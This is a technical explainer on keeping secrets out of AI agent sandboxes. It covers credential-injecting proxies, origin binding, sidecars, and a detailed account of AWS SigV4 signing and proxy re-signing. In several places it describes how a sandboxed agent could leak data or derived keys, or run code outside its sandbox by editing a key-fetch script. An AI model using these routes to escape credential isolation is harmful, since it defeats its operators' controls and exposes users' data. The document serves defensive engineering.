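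A host on only the first list can receive requests but not the secret. A host on only the second is unreachable in a restricted sandbox, so OpenAI tells developers to include every credential host in the first list too. According to OpenAI, a sandbox can connect to any host unless the developer or a saved template limits it. Without such a limit, the token still goes only to `api.github.com`, but the agent can send anything it has read, such as the user's source code, to any server.

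Redirects are another reason the lists differ. When a program asks GitHub's API for an archive of a repository, GitHub redirects it to a different host for the download. OpenAI requires a separate network entry for each redirect destination. The download host doesn't need to be on the credential's list, because GitHub puts temporary authorization for private archives in the redirect URL.

Other systems also separate permission to contact a host from permission to send it a secret. In E2B, a rule that adds a secret to requests for a host doesn't change whether the sandbox can reach that host, so a developer who writes only that rule has not restricted network access. Zhao blocks a request containing a placeholder if the sandbox may contact the host but the secret may not be sent there. Docker adds a third check for kits, which are packages that configure a sandbox and can come from outside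 the company. The kit's author declares where each credential will be sent, and the user must approve those destinations before the proxy sends anything there.

Kenney and colleagues tested this restriction on where a secret can go, known as origin binding, in their company's product. Code in a sandbox with a GitHub connector called GitHub without a token and received an authenticated user's details, so the proxy must have added the token. The code also called services that return whatever headers they receive, and none returned a token. Another request, to OpenAI's API, returned a missing-authentication error. A sandbox with no working network would also have leaked nothing, but the successful GitHub call shows that the network worked.

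All 16 security checks in the study gave the expected results. But the study covered only two connectors and did not include tests of redirects or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a host name after a program has checked it. *Tracekit Box* defends against rebinding by looking up the address once, checking it, and connecting to that address.

### Where the proxy runs

Docker's local sandboxes run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and use a proxy that runs outside it on the user's computer. The keys usually stay in the computer's keychain, so the user doesn't have to give them to another company. Docker can also run a command on the user's computer to fetch a key, for example from a password manager. A script that fetches keys must be stored where the sandbox can't write. If the agent could edit the script, the next lookup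 would run the agent's code outside the sandbox with the user's privileges.

A local proxy also connects through the user's own network. According to Docker's *Architecture*, it follows the computer's routes and can pass web traffic through a company's existing proxy. If the network policy permits it, an agent may reach internal company services that a remote sandbox couldn't. This helps developers who use those services, but it makes a careless network rule more dangerous.

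The virtual machine matters as much as the proxy. Varlock can run its proxy on a developer's computer without a sandbox, in which case the proxy and the agent share a user account. The agent receives only placeholders, but it could start a separate process and fetch the secrets from wherever the proxy gets them. Varlock therefore recommends adding a sandbox to isolate the agent from the secrets.

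A company that runs its own servers can put the proxy in a sidecar, a second container that runs alongside the agent's. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leaked key could expose patient records. The agent sends requests for Anthropic's models to a port on its own machine, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards them. The sidecar can also limit the rate, destination and size of requests.

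An audit of the company's machines in March 2026 shows why it wanted this. One agent's shell startup file contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and a key for Amazon's AI model service. Another agent's contained a key for the same service. On two machines, every local user could read the configuration file containing an agent's credentials. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day, but less serious findings about credentials scattered in workspace files on two machines remained open. Six of the nine machines had no significant findings.

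The fixes were weaker than isolation. Restricting a configuration file to its owner keeps other users out, but an agent that uses the keys directly must still be able to read them. Maiti reports that the company removed the keys from startup files and that it saved backups, which presumably still contained the keys. Maiti doesn't mention anyone replacing the keys.

The audit also provides little evidence of how well sidecars work. Maiti's abstract presents the architecture as deployed, but the fleet's history lists the sidecar as part of a "current migration target", and the latest machine image in that history still stored credentials in files. The findings are evidence of the problem, but the claim that a sidecar eliminates it is based on the design.

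Sidecars have their own weakness in Kubernetes, which Maiti's design uses to run containers. Containers grouped in a unit called a pod share a network address, and standard network policies apply to the whole pod, so an agent can contact any host that its sidecar can. The agent's direct requests would lack the key, but they would bypass the sidecar's limits, and an attacker could attach their own key. Modal's example includes a test of this, in which code in the sandbox tries to connect directly to the service and fails.

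LangSmith and E2B run the proxy in their own networks, so the sandbox's owner doesn't have to operate one, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox doesn't land on the user's computer. The provider can also set safer defaults, such as LangSmith's proxy normally refusing to connect to private network addresses. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a system that gives developers more control, because they write the code that handles outgoing requests. That code runs on Cloudflare's platform outside the sandbox, where it can hold secrets.

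A provider that adds the secret to requests can read both the secret and the decrypted traffic. With LangChain's option to fetch credentials from the developer's own server, the long-lived secret stays with the developer and the provider receives a token that expires. The provider still sees the contents of every request to which it adds that token.

A local proxy is usually the better choice for a developer working alone, because the keys are already on the developer's computer and needn't go anywhere else. A company whose agents run in a provider's sandboxes gains less from running its own proxy, because the provider can already see what happens inside those sandboxes.

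### What injection doesn't cover

Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, many of them only because they keep their own list of certificate authorities and ignore the system's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dealing with this by adding the proxy's certificate authority to the lists used by individual programming languages and configuring common package managers to use it. LangChain sets environment variables that direct common tools to the right list.

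Certificate pinning is harder to handle because a program that pins accepts only a particular certificate or key for a service, so adding a certificate authority to its trusted list doesn't help. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* concludes that a proxy must not intercept such programs' connections. The programs can then reach the service, but the proxy can't add a secret to their requests.

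Protocols other than HTTP have no HTTP headers for a web proxy to rewrite. LangChain's proxy passes connections to PostgreSQL and Redis databases through unchanged, so a program that needs a database password must get it some other way. Replacing a placeholder in database traffic often wouldn't work either. With PostgreSQL's current default method, the client proves that it knows the password without sending it, so the traffic contains nothing to replace.

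SSH logins can use ssh-agent, which keeps the private keys out of the sandbox. Docker makes the user's ssh-agent available to sandboxed programs by default, although kits in its newest format must request it. An operator who thinks only about API keys may not realize that the AI agent can also log in to the user's servers if the network rules allow it.

Newer web protocols can also cause problems. Varlock's proxy supports only HTTP/1.1 on hosts that receive secrets, which excludes gRPC (a system for calls between programs) and WebSockets (which keep a connection open for messages in both directions). LangChain drops QUIC, which HTTP/3 runs on, and most clients then fall back to an older version of HTTP that the proxy can handle.

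The platform may also limit where injection is available. OpenAI supplies placeholder credentials only to sandboxes that it hosts. A company that runs OpenAI's agents in its own sandboxes, perhaps because the agents need access to a private network, has to provide its own proxy. It could use Infisical's or build a sidecar, but it must also maintain the certificates and network rules.

Injection can't help a program that needs the secret for a calculation inside the sandbox. A script that decrypts a backup needs the real decryption key, and a web application that checks signatures on incoming messages needs the real shared secret. With a placeholder, the script fails and the application rejects every genuine message. Requests that a program signs itself also fail, because the program computes the signature with the placeholder before the request reaches the proxy, and the service rejects that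 signature.

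## How AWS signs requests, and why a placeholder key fails

AWS customers sign their requests with Signature Version 4 (SigV4), a scheme AWS introduced in 2012. Other companies use it too. *SigV4 authentication is surprisingly complicated* (Iaso, 2026) describes implementing it at Tigris, whose file storage works with programs written for AWS, and notes that Google Cloud Storage can accept it.

An AWS access key has two parts. The access key ID identifies the key, much as a username identifies an account, and isn't secret. A customer's program derives its signing keys from the other part, the secret access key. AWS has the same secret, so it can derive the same keys to check signatures.

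### Hashes and keyed hashes

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SigV4 uses one called SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. The fastest known way to recover the input from the output is to guess.

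A hash alone can't prove who sent a message, because anyone can compute it. HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) adds a secret key to the calculation. Brandwine (2022), in *A day in the life of a billion requests*, a talk by an AWS security engineer, gives a simplified definition:

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = *H*(*k* + *H*(*k* + *m*))

Here *H* is the hash function, *k* is the key, *m* is the message, and + joins two strings. The full definition also combines each copy of *k* with a different constant. Hashing twice prevents a forgery that would work against *H*(*k* + *m*) alone. In that forgery, an attacker who has a message and its hash adds text to the end of the message and computes the new hash without knowing *k*.

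AWS designed its first signatures around 2006, when encrypting every connection would have been too slow for some customers' devices. Some requests therefore traveled unencrypted, and an eavesdropper could have copied any secret they contained. Public-key signatures were also slow, though they would have let customers sign with a private key that AWS didn't need, since it could check the result with the matching public key. Even Brandwine's modern laptop makes only about 600 of these signatures a second on one processor core, while it can hash more than two gigabytes of data in the same time. AWS chose HMAC for its speed, even though any server that can check a signature with the customer's secret can also forge one.

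### Signing a request, step by step

AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* includes worked examples with a dummy access key so that programmers can check their code. In one, a program asks S3, AWS's file storage service, to list at most two files whose names begin with J in a storage bucket named `examplebucket`. The access key ID is `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, the secret access key is `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY`, and the time is midnight UTC on May 24, 2013.

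The program first writes the request in a standard form, which AWS calls the canonical request. Software that relays a request may reorder its headers or add spaces without changing its meaning, but even one extra space would change the hash. The program and AWS therefore both put header names in lowercase, sort the headers, trim spaces, and encode and sort the parameters in the query string (the part of an address after the question mark). These rules are easy to get wrong, and AWS had to replace the first public version of its signatures after finding a problem with them in 2008.

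| Line | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET` | Method |
| 2 | `/` | Path |
| 3 | `max-keys=2&prefix=J` | Query string |
| 4 | `host:examplebucket.s3.amazonaws.com` | Header: server name |
| 5 | `x-amz-content-sha256:e3b0…b855` | Header: hash of the body |
| 6 | `x-amz-date:20130524T000000Z` | Header: time of the request |
| 7 | (empty) | End of the headers |
| 8 | `host;x-amz-content-sha256;x-amz-date` | List of signed headers |
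| 9 | `e3b0…b855` | Hash of the body, or payload |

The request has no body, so lines 5 and 9 contain the hash of an empty string. The full hash is `e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855`. The program joins the nine lines with newline characters and hashes the result.

It then builds the string to sign, which has four lines:

```
AWS4-HMAC-SHA256
20130524T000000Z
20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request
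df57d21db20da04d7fa30298dd4488ba3a2b47ca3a489c74750e0f1e7df1b9b7
```

The string to sign contains the algorithm, the time, the credential scope, and the hash of the canonical request. The credential scope limits the signature to one date, one AWS region (a group of data centers, here in Virginia) and one service, and always ends with `aws4_request`.

The program doesn't sign this string with the secret access key directly. It derives a narrower key through a chain of four HMACs, then uses that key for a fifth:

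```
kDate     = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20130524")
kRegion   = HMAC(kDate, "us-east-1")
kService  = HMAC(kRegion, "s3")
kSigning  = HMAC(kService, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(kSigning, string to sign)
```

Each step passes 32 raw bytes to the next, and only the final signature should be converted to hexadecimal text. A program that converts the bytes earlier produces the wrong signature. For this request, AWS gives the signature as `34b48302e7b5fa45bde8084f4b7868a86f0a534bc59db6670ed5711ef69dc6f7`.

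Finally, the program adds an Authorization header containing the algorithm's name, the access key ID, the credential scope, the list of signed headers, and the signature. AWS then uses the ID to look up the secret, rebuilds the canonical request from what it received, and repeats the calculation. If the two signatures differ, AWS rejects the request with the error SignatureDoesNotMatch.

### Changing one part of the request

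Another of AWS's examples has the same access key, bucket and time, but the program requests the bucket's lifecycle rules, which control when S3 archives or deletes old files. The two requests differ only in their query strings.

| Value | Listing files | Reading lifecycle rules |
|---|---|---|
| Query string | `max-keys=2&prefix=J` | `lifecycle=` |
| Hash of the body | `e3b0…b855` | Same |
| Time and scope | May 24, 2013, `us-east-1`, `s3` | Same |
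| Hash of the canonical request | `df57d21d…f1b9b7` | `9766c798…7395ca` |
| kSigning | Depends on secret, date, region and service | Same |
| Signature | `34b48302…9dc6f7` | `fea454ca…783543` |

The new query string changes the hash of the canonical request, and therefore the signature. kSigning stays the same because the first four steps don't use anything specific to the individual request.

Changing the date changes kSigning. AWS doesn't print the key for its S3 examples, but it has published values for IAM, the service that manages AWS users and permissions. tanaikech's *Examples of How to Derive a Signing Key for Signature Version 4* reproduces the value for February 15, 2012, in `us-east-1`, which begins `f4780e2d`. A test in *oy-cli 0.10.0*, an AI coding tool, uses the same secret, region and service with the date August 30, 2015, and checks for a key that begins `c4afb1cc`. Both calculations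 use the secret above with its second slash changed to a plus sign.

### Why the proxy finds nothing to replace

Suppose an operator gives the sandbox the real access key ID but sets the secret access key to `PLACEHOLDER`. When the agent runs AWS's command-line tool, the tool computes kDate from `AWS4PLACEHOLDER` and the date, then completes the other steps as usual. Signing produces no error, because HMAC accepts any string as a key.

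The proxy then searches the outgoing request for `PLACEHOLDER` and doesn't find it, because the tool used the word only as an input to the first HMAC when it computed the signature. If the proxy forwards the request unchanged, AWS computes the signature with the real secret, gets a different result, and rejects the request.

Using a placeholder for the access key ID as well doesn't help. The proxy could find that placeholder in the Authorization header and replace it without altering the signature calculation, because the ID isn't part of the string to sign. But AWS would then look up the real secret for the real ID, and the signature would still be wrong because it was made with the placeholder secret.

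The proxy has to discard the signature made with the placeholder key and compute a new one with the real key, as NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes. It can't convert the old signature into the correct one, because knowing the HMAC of a string under one key doesn't help compute its HMAC under another. It also can't overwrite the Authorization header with a stored value, as it can for a bearer token, because the correct value is different for every request.

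Even a correct signature fails if the proxy later changes anything it covers. If the sandbox had a working AWS key, the agent could use it to upload a configuration file containing a placeholder for the mapping service's key. If the proxy then replaced that placeholder, the file would no longer match the signed hash of the body. Changes that look harmless can also break the signature. S3 treats `my-object//example` and `my-object/example` as different files, so a proxy that removes the extra slash both breaks the signature and requests the wrong file. AWS advises developers who get a signature error to check whether a proxy has modified the request.

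Temporary credentials include a session token, which the program does send, so the proxy could find a placeholder for it in the request. S3 requires programs to sign the header that contains the token, so replacing the placeholder would change the canonical request. AWS says some other services let a program add the token after signing. For those services, replacing the token would leave the canonical request unchanged, but the signature would still be wrong if the program had computed it with a placeholder secret.

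Requests made with temporary credentials do include the secret, but in a form that only AWS can read. According to Brandwine, AWS doesn't store the temporary keys it issues. Instead, STS encrypts the secret inside the session token, and AWS decrypts the token when a request arrives. The proxy therefore can't search the token for a placeholder or insert a different secret.

### What a signature protects

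A signature protects the parts of a request that it covers. A program must sign the host name and almost all headers whose names begin with `x-amz-`. AWS recommends signing other headers too, but advises against signing those that intermediaries often change, such as `User-Agent`, which names the client software.

Anyone who obtains a signed request can alter the unsigned parts without invalidating the signature, as AWS's *Authenticating Requests (Amazon Signature Version 4)* warns. In one of AWS's examples, a program requests the first ten bytes of a file and signs the Range header, which sets that limit. If Range were unsigned, someone who intercepted the request could remove the limit and download the whole file. S3 also lets a program leave the body unsigned, in which case the signature doesn't protect the uploaded data.

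Someone who copies a valid request can replay it, or send it again, for a short time because the scheme has no single-use number that would let AWS recognize the copy. AWS instead rejects requests whose timestamps are too old. The limit is five minutes in most cases and fifteen for S3, to allow for slow connections and inaccurate clocks. Replaying a request to list files does little harm, but Brandwine points out that replaying a request for a server could leave the customer paying for two, and replaying a password reset could be worse.

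Changing the signature with every request also protects against attacks that recover a repeated secret. Researchers once published an attack on older versions of TLS that could recover a value, such as a session cookie, if it appeared in the same place in many requests. AWS told customers that its APIs were unaffected, because an AWS request contains no fixed secret.

### Giving the sandbox only the derived key

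An operator could avoid re-signing by computing kSigning outside the sandbox and giving the agent only that key. The agent could then sign its own requests, and nobody could work backwards from kSigning to the secret access key.

AWS designed the chain so that one system could give another a limited key. Before 2012, every AWS service in a region relied on a central service to check each signature, so a failure there would have stopped all of them. AWS could have given each service a copy of the customer's secret, but then S3, for example, could have signed requests to every other service in the customer's name. With SigV4, the central service gives S3 only kSigning, which S3 keeps for a few minutes to check further requests itself. AWS also uses the chain for regions that customers must choose to enable, such as Hong Kong. It sends each of these regions a key already derived for the date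 and region, and the region's servers compute the last two steps.

Customers can share derived keys too. AWS suggests giving kSigning to servers that use S3, so that the secret access key can stay in one place. Tigris similarly sends derived keys to a cache in the customer's own data center. The cache uses them to check requests locally and, as Iaso explains, never needs the secrets they were derived from.

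For an agent, this would limit the damage from a leak. A thief who stole kSigning from the S3 example couldn't use it to start a server, which requires a different AWS service, or to read files in Frankfurt, which is a different region. But within S3 in `us-east-1`, the thief could do anything the customer's access key permits, from any computer. That may include reading or deleting every file. This arrangement is not credential isolation, because code in the sandbox can read kSigning and send it elsewhere.

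The signing key may also last longer than a day. Brandwine gives its life as 24 hours, and Iaso says it stops working when the date changes in UTC. But according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Signature Version 4 Authentication Specific Policy Keys*, an S3 signing key is valid for up to seven days. How long it works depends on how the customer sends the signature. If the signature is in an Authorization header, the request's timestamp must be recent and match the date in the scope, so yesterday's key stops working within minutes of midnight UTC. S3 also accepts presigned URLs, which contain a signature and can last seven days. A thief with an old kSigning could create such a URL days later by giving it the old date. An operator can shorten this period with a bucket policy, and AWS gives an example that rejects presigned URLs more than ten minutes old.

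A kSigning derived from temporary credentials would expire earlier, but the agent would also need the session token. An operator willing to put temporary credentials in the sandbox could provide the whole set, which ordinary AWS tools already accept. STS can also restrict temporary credentials with a policy, such as one that only allows reading one bucket, whereas the key chain can't limit a key to anything narrower than a service.

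Sharing kSigning is also inconvenient. AWS's libraries derive kSigning from the secret access key, so if an operator supplied kSigning in place of that key, the libraries would repeat the derivation and produce the wrong signature. The operator would have to modify the agent's tools and supply a new kSigning for every service, region and day, and the agent could still leak each one.

### SigV4A

An ordinary SigV4 signature works in only one region. This is a problem for features such as S3's Multi-Region Access Points, where a customer sends a request to one address and AWS chooses which region handles it. For these, AWS uses an extension called SigV4A, which replaces the final HMAC with a public-key signature.

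The program derives a key pair from the secret access key and the access key ID, using a function built on HMAC to produce a 256-bit number *c*. If *c* is greater than *n* − 2, where *n* is a fixed number set by the scheme's elliptic curve, the program increases a counter and tries again. Otherwise the private key is *k* = *c* + 1, and the public key is *Q* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. The program signs with *k*, and AWS checks the signature with *Q*. Nobody can sign with *Q*, so AWS can distribute it to many regions without letting any of them forge a customer's requests.

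SigV4A omits the region from the credential scope and lists the permitted regions in a signed header, which can include a wildcard such as `us-west-*`. The signature still covers the canonical request, so changing any signed part invalidates it.

A placeholder fails here too, because the program derives the wrong private key from it and produces a signature that doesn't match the customer's real public key. In this version, unlike ordinary SigV4, the private key also depends on the access key ID, so a program with the right secret but a placeholder ID would sign incorrectly.

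Giving the sandbox SigV4A's derived private key would be riskier than giving it kSigning. According to AWS, SigV4A uses the same key for every date, service and region. A thief could use it wherever AWS accepts SigV4A and the customer's permissions allow the request, until someone disabled the access key.

A proxy that signs requests for an agent must choose the right signature version, SigV4 or SigV4A. The proxy from Aembit, a company that manages credentials for software, chooses based on the host name. If the name includes a region, the proxy uses SigV4 for that region. Otherwise it uses SigV4A with a wildcard that covers all regions.

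## Signing the request again at the proxy

In re-signing, a proxy that holds the real AWS key discards the signature made with the placeholder key and computes one that AWS accepts. Most of the agent's AWS tools work unchanged because they find an access key in the usual place, sign with it, and get an ordinary response.

### One Bedrock call, step by step

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox system for agents, re-signs requests to AWS. A gateway server manages the sandboxes and stores their credentials, and a proxy handles their outgoing requests. An operator stores the AWS key in a record called a provider, attaches the provider to a sandbox, and writes a network policy. NVIDIA's example policy for Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, names the host, turns on signing, sets the service name to `bedrock`, and allows only POST requests to paths matching `/model/*/invoke`.

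In the sandbox, the operator sets both parts of the access key to the word `placeholder`. Suppose the agent's script then sends a question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through boto3, AWS's library for Python.

1. Boto3 writes the request, signs it with the placeholder key, and sends it.
2. The proxy decrypts the request and makes two checks, which NVIDIA's *Providers* describes. The network policy must allow both the calling program and the destination, and the credential must be bound to that host, port and path. If only the binding is missing, the proxy returns a 403 error.
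3. The proxy removes the old authentication headers.
4. It takes the region from the host name and the service from the policy.
5. It fetches the real key from the provider. If either part is missing, the request fails.
6. It reads the whole body, hashes it, and computes a new signature with the current time.
7. It sends the request to Bedrock and returns the response to the script.

*feat(sandbox): proxy-side AWS SigV4 credential signing for CONNECT tunnels* (Jaggars, 2026), an early version of the code, includes tests that run a request like this through the signer. The headers change as follows.

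| Header | From the sandbox | To AWS |
|---|---|---|
| `Host` | `bedrock-runtime.us-east-2.amazonaws.com` | Same |
| `Content-Type` | `application/json` | Same |
| `User-Agent` | `my-agent/1.0` | Same, but unsigned |
| `X-Amz-Date` | Time on the sandbox's clock | Time on the proxy's clock |
| `X-Amz-Content-Sha256` | Hash of the body, if the client sends one | Hash that the proxy computed |
| `X-Amz-Security-Token` | Absent | Session token, if the real credentials are temporary |
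| `Authorization`: key and scope | `placeholder/…/us-east-2/bedrock/aws4_request` | `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE/…/us-east-2/bedrock/aws4_request` |
| `Authorization`: signature | Made with the placeholder | Made with the real key |

The operator has to supply the service name because the proxy can't reliably derive it from the host name. This host begins with `bedrock-runtime`, but the credential scope must contain `bedrock`. If the proxy copied the first part of the host name, AWS would reject the signature.

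The proxy also has to choose which headers to sign. Jaggars' first version kept all the client's ordinary headers but signed only the host, content type and content length. That was enough for Bedrock. But AWS requires a signature to cover every `x-amz-` header, so an S3 upload that specified a storage class in such a header would have failed. A revision the next day signed everything except a short list of headers that software along the way may change, such as `User-Agent` and `Connection`.

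Signing has to be the last change the proxy makes. *AWS Request Signing*, the documentation for an experimental feature of the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, warns that Envoy may alter the host, address or body after computing a signature. Operators can avoid this by moving signing to the end of Envoy's processing. LangSmith's proxy can label requests with an agent's name or a cost center, and it adds those labels before signing. OpenShell avoids one such conflict by rejecting any policy that enables both signing and placeholder replacement in the body for the same endpoint.

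### Signing the body or streaming it

The signature travels in a header, and headers go out before the body. A proxy that signs the hash of the body must therefore receive the entire body before it can send anything to AWS. OpenShell holds at most 10 MiB per request and rejects larger requests. Without a limit, one agent uploading a large file could exhaust the proxy's memory. Even with this limit, a thousand simultaneous requests could occupy about ten gigabytes. Envoy has a configurable limit and returns error 413 (request too large) when a request exceeds it.

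The alternative is to leave the body unsigned, which AWS lets a client do by putting the string `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in the canonical request in place of the body's hash, and in the `x-amz-content-sha256` header. The proxy can then sign the headers immediately and pass the body through as it arrives. S3 accepts this, but NVIDIA lists Bedrock among the services that require a signed body. A Bedrock request larger than 10 MiB, perhaps one with many images, therefore can't go through OpenShell's signer.

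With an unsigned payload, AWS can't detect whether someone changed the body after the proxy signed the headers. TLS still protects the body between the proxy and AWS, so this matters mainly if another program decrypts the traffic in between. Re-signing weakens the check even when the body is signed, because the new hash covers whatever the proxy received. If the body was corrupted before it reached the proxy, the new hash would match the corrupted body and AWS wouldn't detect the error. A proxy could catch this by comparing the client's hash with its own, which requires no key, but Jaggars' code discards the client's hash.

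OpenShell can force either method or choose one automatically. In automatic mode it follows the choice that the client announced in `x-amz-content-sha256`.

| Client's header value | What OpenShell's proxy does |
|---|---|
| A hash | Holds the body and signs its hash |
| `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` | Signs the headers and streams the body |
| `STREAMING-UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD-TRAILER` | Signs the headers and streams the body |
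| No header, but a stated content length | Holds the body and signs its hash |
| No header and no content length | Signs the headers and streams the body |
| `STREAMING-AWS4-HMAC-SHA256-PAYLOAD` | Not supported |

Some clients wait for the server's approval before they send a large body. Boto3 does this for S3 uploads by sending the headers with `Expect: 100-continue` and waiting for an interim reply. A proxy that needs the body before it can sign would wait forever for AWS to reply to a request it hasn't sent. Jaggars' proxy therefore sends the interim reply itself and removes the header, so AWS can't reject an upload before the client starts sending the file.

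### Why chunk signatures can't pass through

S3 also lets a client sign an upload in pieces, so that the client doesn't have to hash a large file before sending it. As AWS explains, the client first signs the headers to produce a seed signature, *s*₀. Each chunk then gets its own signature, which depends on the one before:

*s*ₙ = HMAC(kSigning, … + *s*ₙ₋₁ + *H*("") + *H*(chunk *n*))

The omitted part contains the algorithm, time and scope. Because the signatures form a chain, nobody can remove or reorder chunks without breaking it. AWS works through an example with a 65 KB file that contains only the letter *a*.

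| Part of the upload | Data | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | None | `4f232c43…80a0a9` |
| Chunk 1 | 65,536 bytes | `ad80c730…288648` |
| Chunk 2 | 1,024 bytes | `0055627c…ef5497` |
| Final chunk | 0 bytes | `b6c6ea8a…449df9` |

The chunk signatures are in the body, each on the line before its chunk's data. If the client signed with a placeholder key, all four signatures are wrong. If the proxy replaced only the seed signature, AWS would reject the first chunk because its signature was computed with the wrong key.

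To repair the upload, the proxy has to parse the body, compute a new signature for every chunk, and write it over the old one. This takes less memory than signing the whole body because the proxy needs to hold only one chunk at a time. AWS requires chunks of at least 8 KB and recommends at least 64 KB. The upload stays the same length because every signature has 64 digits. Aembit re-signs uploads this way and supports every S3 signing method that uses headers, but it doesn't support signed chunks from a client that also compresses its requests.

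On June 2, 2026, Jaggars made OpenShell's proxy reject chunk-signed uploads, then found that boto3 sent one during an ordinary upload. The next version relabeled all chunked uploads as unsigned and streamed them through. In the patch's GitHub pull request, Jaggars (jhjaggars, 2026) argued that AWS accepts unsigned chunks over HTTPS and reported successful uploads to S3. NVIDIA's current guide nevertheless lists chunk-signed uploads as unsupported in automatic mode and tells operators to choose the unsigned method explicitly. It doesn't explain what happens to the old chunk signatures, which are still in the body. An operator who follows this advice should upload a test file, download it and compare it with the original.

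Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* describes a stricter signer that blocks all chunked uploads, including unsigned ones. Current AWS libraries use chunks by default for S3 uploads because they add a checksum after the data. In its error message, Varlock tells developers to turn off this default by setting `requestChecksumCalculation` to `WHEN_REQUIRED`. OpenShell lets unsigned chunks through with their checksum. The checksum catches accidental damage but can't rule out tampering, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new one.

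### Finding the region and service

OpenShell reads the region from the host name, but AWS host names take many forms. Jaggars' first version used the second part of the name as the region, which works for `sts.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` but returns `s3` for `bucket.s3.amazonaws.com`. Jaggars later required a hyphen followed by a digit, as in `us-east-1`, and made the proxy assume `us-east-1` if it found no such part, which is wrong for a bucket in Frankfurt. NVIDIA's guide now tells operators to specify the region whenever the host name doesn't include it.

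Varlock avoids the problem by reading the region and service from the signature it is about to discard, where the client's library has already written them in the credential scope. One rule can therefore cover every AWS service. It also works for services that copy S3's interface but not AWS's host name patterns, such as Cloudflare's R2. The drawback is that code in the sandbox chooses the scope. Operators can list the permitted regions and services, but Varlock allows all of them by default. Varlock also has to block any request without a SigV4 signature, since it would have no scope to read. OpenShell's signer doesn't need the old signature, and in Jaggars' tests it signs requests that never had one.

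The proxy also has to know which hosts to sign requests for. *feat(providers): AWS STS AssumeRole refresh strategy and aws-s3 profile* (russellb, 2026), a proposed extension to OpenShell, at first turned on S3 signing for every host under `amazonaws.com`. After a review, the developer replaced this with four patterns for S3's regional names, such as `*.s3.*.amazonaws.com`, where each asterisk matches exactly one part of the name. The narrower patterns also exclude `bucket.s3.amazonaws.com`, the form that had caused trouble with boto3, so an operator whose tools use it would need to add it.

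LangSmith doesn't let the operator choose which hosts its proxy signs requests for. According to LangChain, the proxy signs only for AWS's standard regional and S3 host names and a few global ones, and it rejects unencrypted requests to them. The operator still has to set a region in the sandbox, because without one most AWS tools stop with an error before they send anything to the proxy.

*AWS SigV4 Proxy*, an older tool from AWS Labs, does much of this, though it wasn't built for agents. It accepts plain HTTP requests on a local port, signs them, and forwards them to the host in the `Host` header. It normally infers the region and service from the hostname, and the operator can specify them when that fails.

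| Signer | Source of the region and service | Source of the real key |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Host name or policy for the region, policy for the service | Stored key, or temporary credentials that the gateway obtains |
| Varlock | Scope in the client's signature | Secrets in the developer's configuration |
| LangSmith | Apparently the host name | Stored key, or a role in the customer's account |
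| Aembit | Host name for the region | Temporary credentials |
| Envoy | Operator's configuration, with other sources for the region | First source that has a key |
| *AWS SigV4 Proxy* | Host name or command-line options | AWS's usual search, or a role |

### Where the real key comes from

The simplest arrangement is to store a permanent access key with the proxy. This keeps the key from the agent, but someone who breaks into the proxy gets a key that works until its owner disables it. Temporary credentials expire, though something has to renew them.

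OpenShell's gateway can get temporary credentials through a role, an AWS identity with its own permissions that other identities may assume. The gateway calls STS, names the role, and receives credentials in three parts. It writes all three to the provider in one operation. If it wrote them separately, the proxy might sign a request with a new ID and an old secret, and AWS would reject it.

The gateway needs its own credentials to call STS. On an AWS server, it can use ambient credentials, which a machine obtains from a source such as a cloud metadata service without an operator supplying them. A gateway elsewhere may need a permanent access key, but the proxy doesn't sign the agent's requests with that key. NVIDIA stores the key separately from the credentials that sandboxes can use and advises operators to pass it in an environment variable rather than a command-line argument.

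LangSmith can assume a role in a customer's AWS account. It uses the same identity for many customers, so a customer who learned the name of another customer's role might ask LangSmith to use it. To prevent this, AWS lets the role's owner require an External ID, a value that anyone assuming the role must supply. LangChain's *aws_auth* specifies that LangSmith supplies this value for each workspace and that clients must not supply it themselves. If customers could choose the value, one could enter another customer's External ID and pass the check.

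Aembit doesn't need to store an AWS key, because it can get temporary credentials from AWS instead. Aembit's *Configure an AWS STS Federation Credential Provider* describes setting up Aembit as an identity provider, which means AWS will accept its signed tokens as proof of identity. Aembit issues a token, and STS exchanges it for credentials for the chosen role.

Envoy searches for a key in a fixed order: its own configuration, environment variables, a credentials file, a token exchange with STS, and finally the metadata service. If an operator forgets to configure a key, the mistake is easy to overlook because Envoy may sign the agent's requests with the ambient credentials of the machine it runs on. Those credentials may permit far more than the operator intended. Restricting Envoy to one source prevents this.

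A proxy can also work without the secret access key. GetPageSpeed distributes an extension for the web server nginx that takes a derived signing key and its credential scope instead. An attacker who broke into this proxy would get only that narrower key, but the operator has to keep supplying new ones.

### Renewing the key during a session

A program that holds its own temporary AWS credentials has to replace them before they expire. With re-signing, the sandbox keeps the same placeholder, and the proxy signs each request with the current key. The operator can therefore use short-lived credentials for agents that run for hours, without restarting anything.

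If renewal fails, LangSmith's proxy keeps using its current credentials until they expire, then rejects requests rather than falling back to a permanent key. OpenShell also refuses to use expired credentials. The agent can't fix either failure from inside the sandbox, so an operator should make sure that someone else is alerted. Otherwise, the agent might spend a long time looking for an error in its own code.

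LangSmith fixes the role when it creates a sandbox, so a developer who wants a different role must create a new sandbox. LangSmith's option for permanent keys doesn't accept a session token, so a developer can't supply temporary credentials obtained elsewhere.

### Presigned URLs

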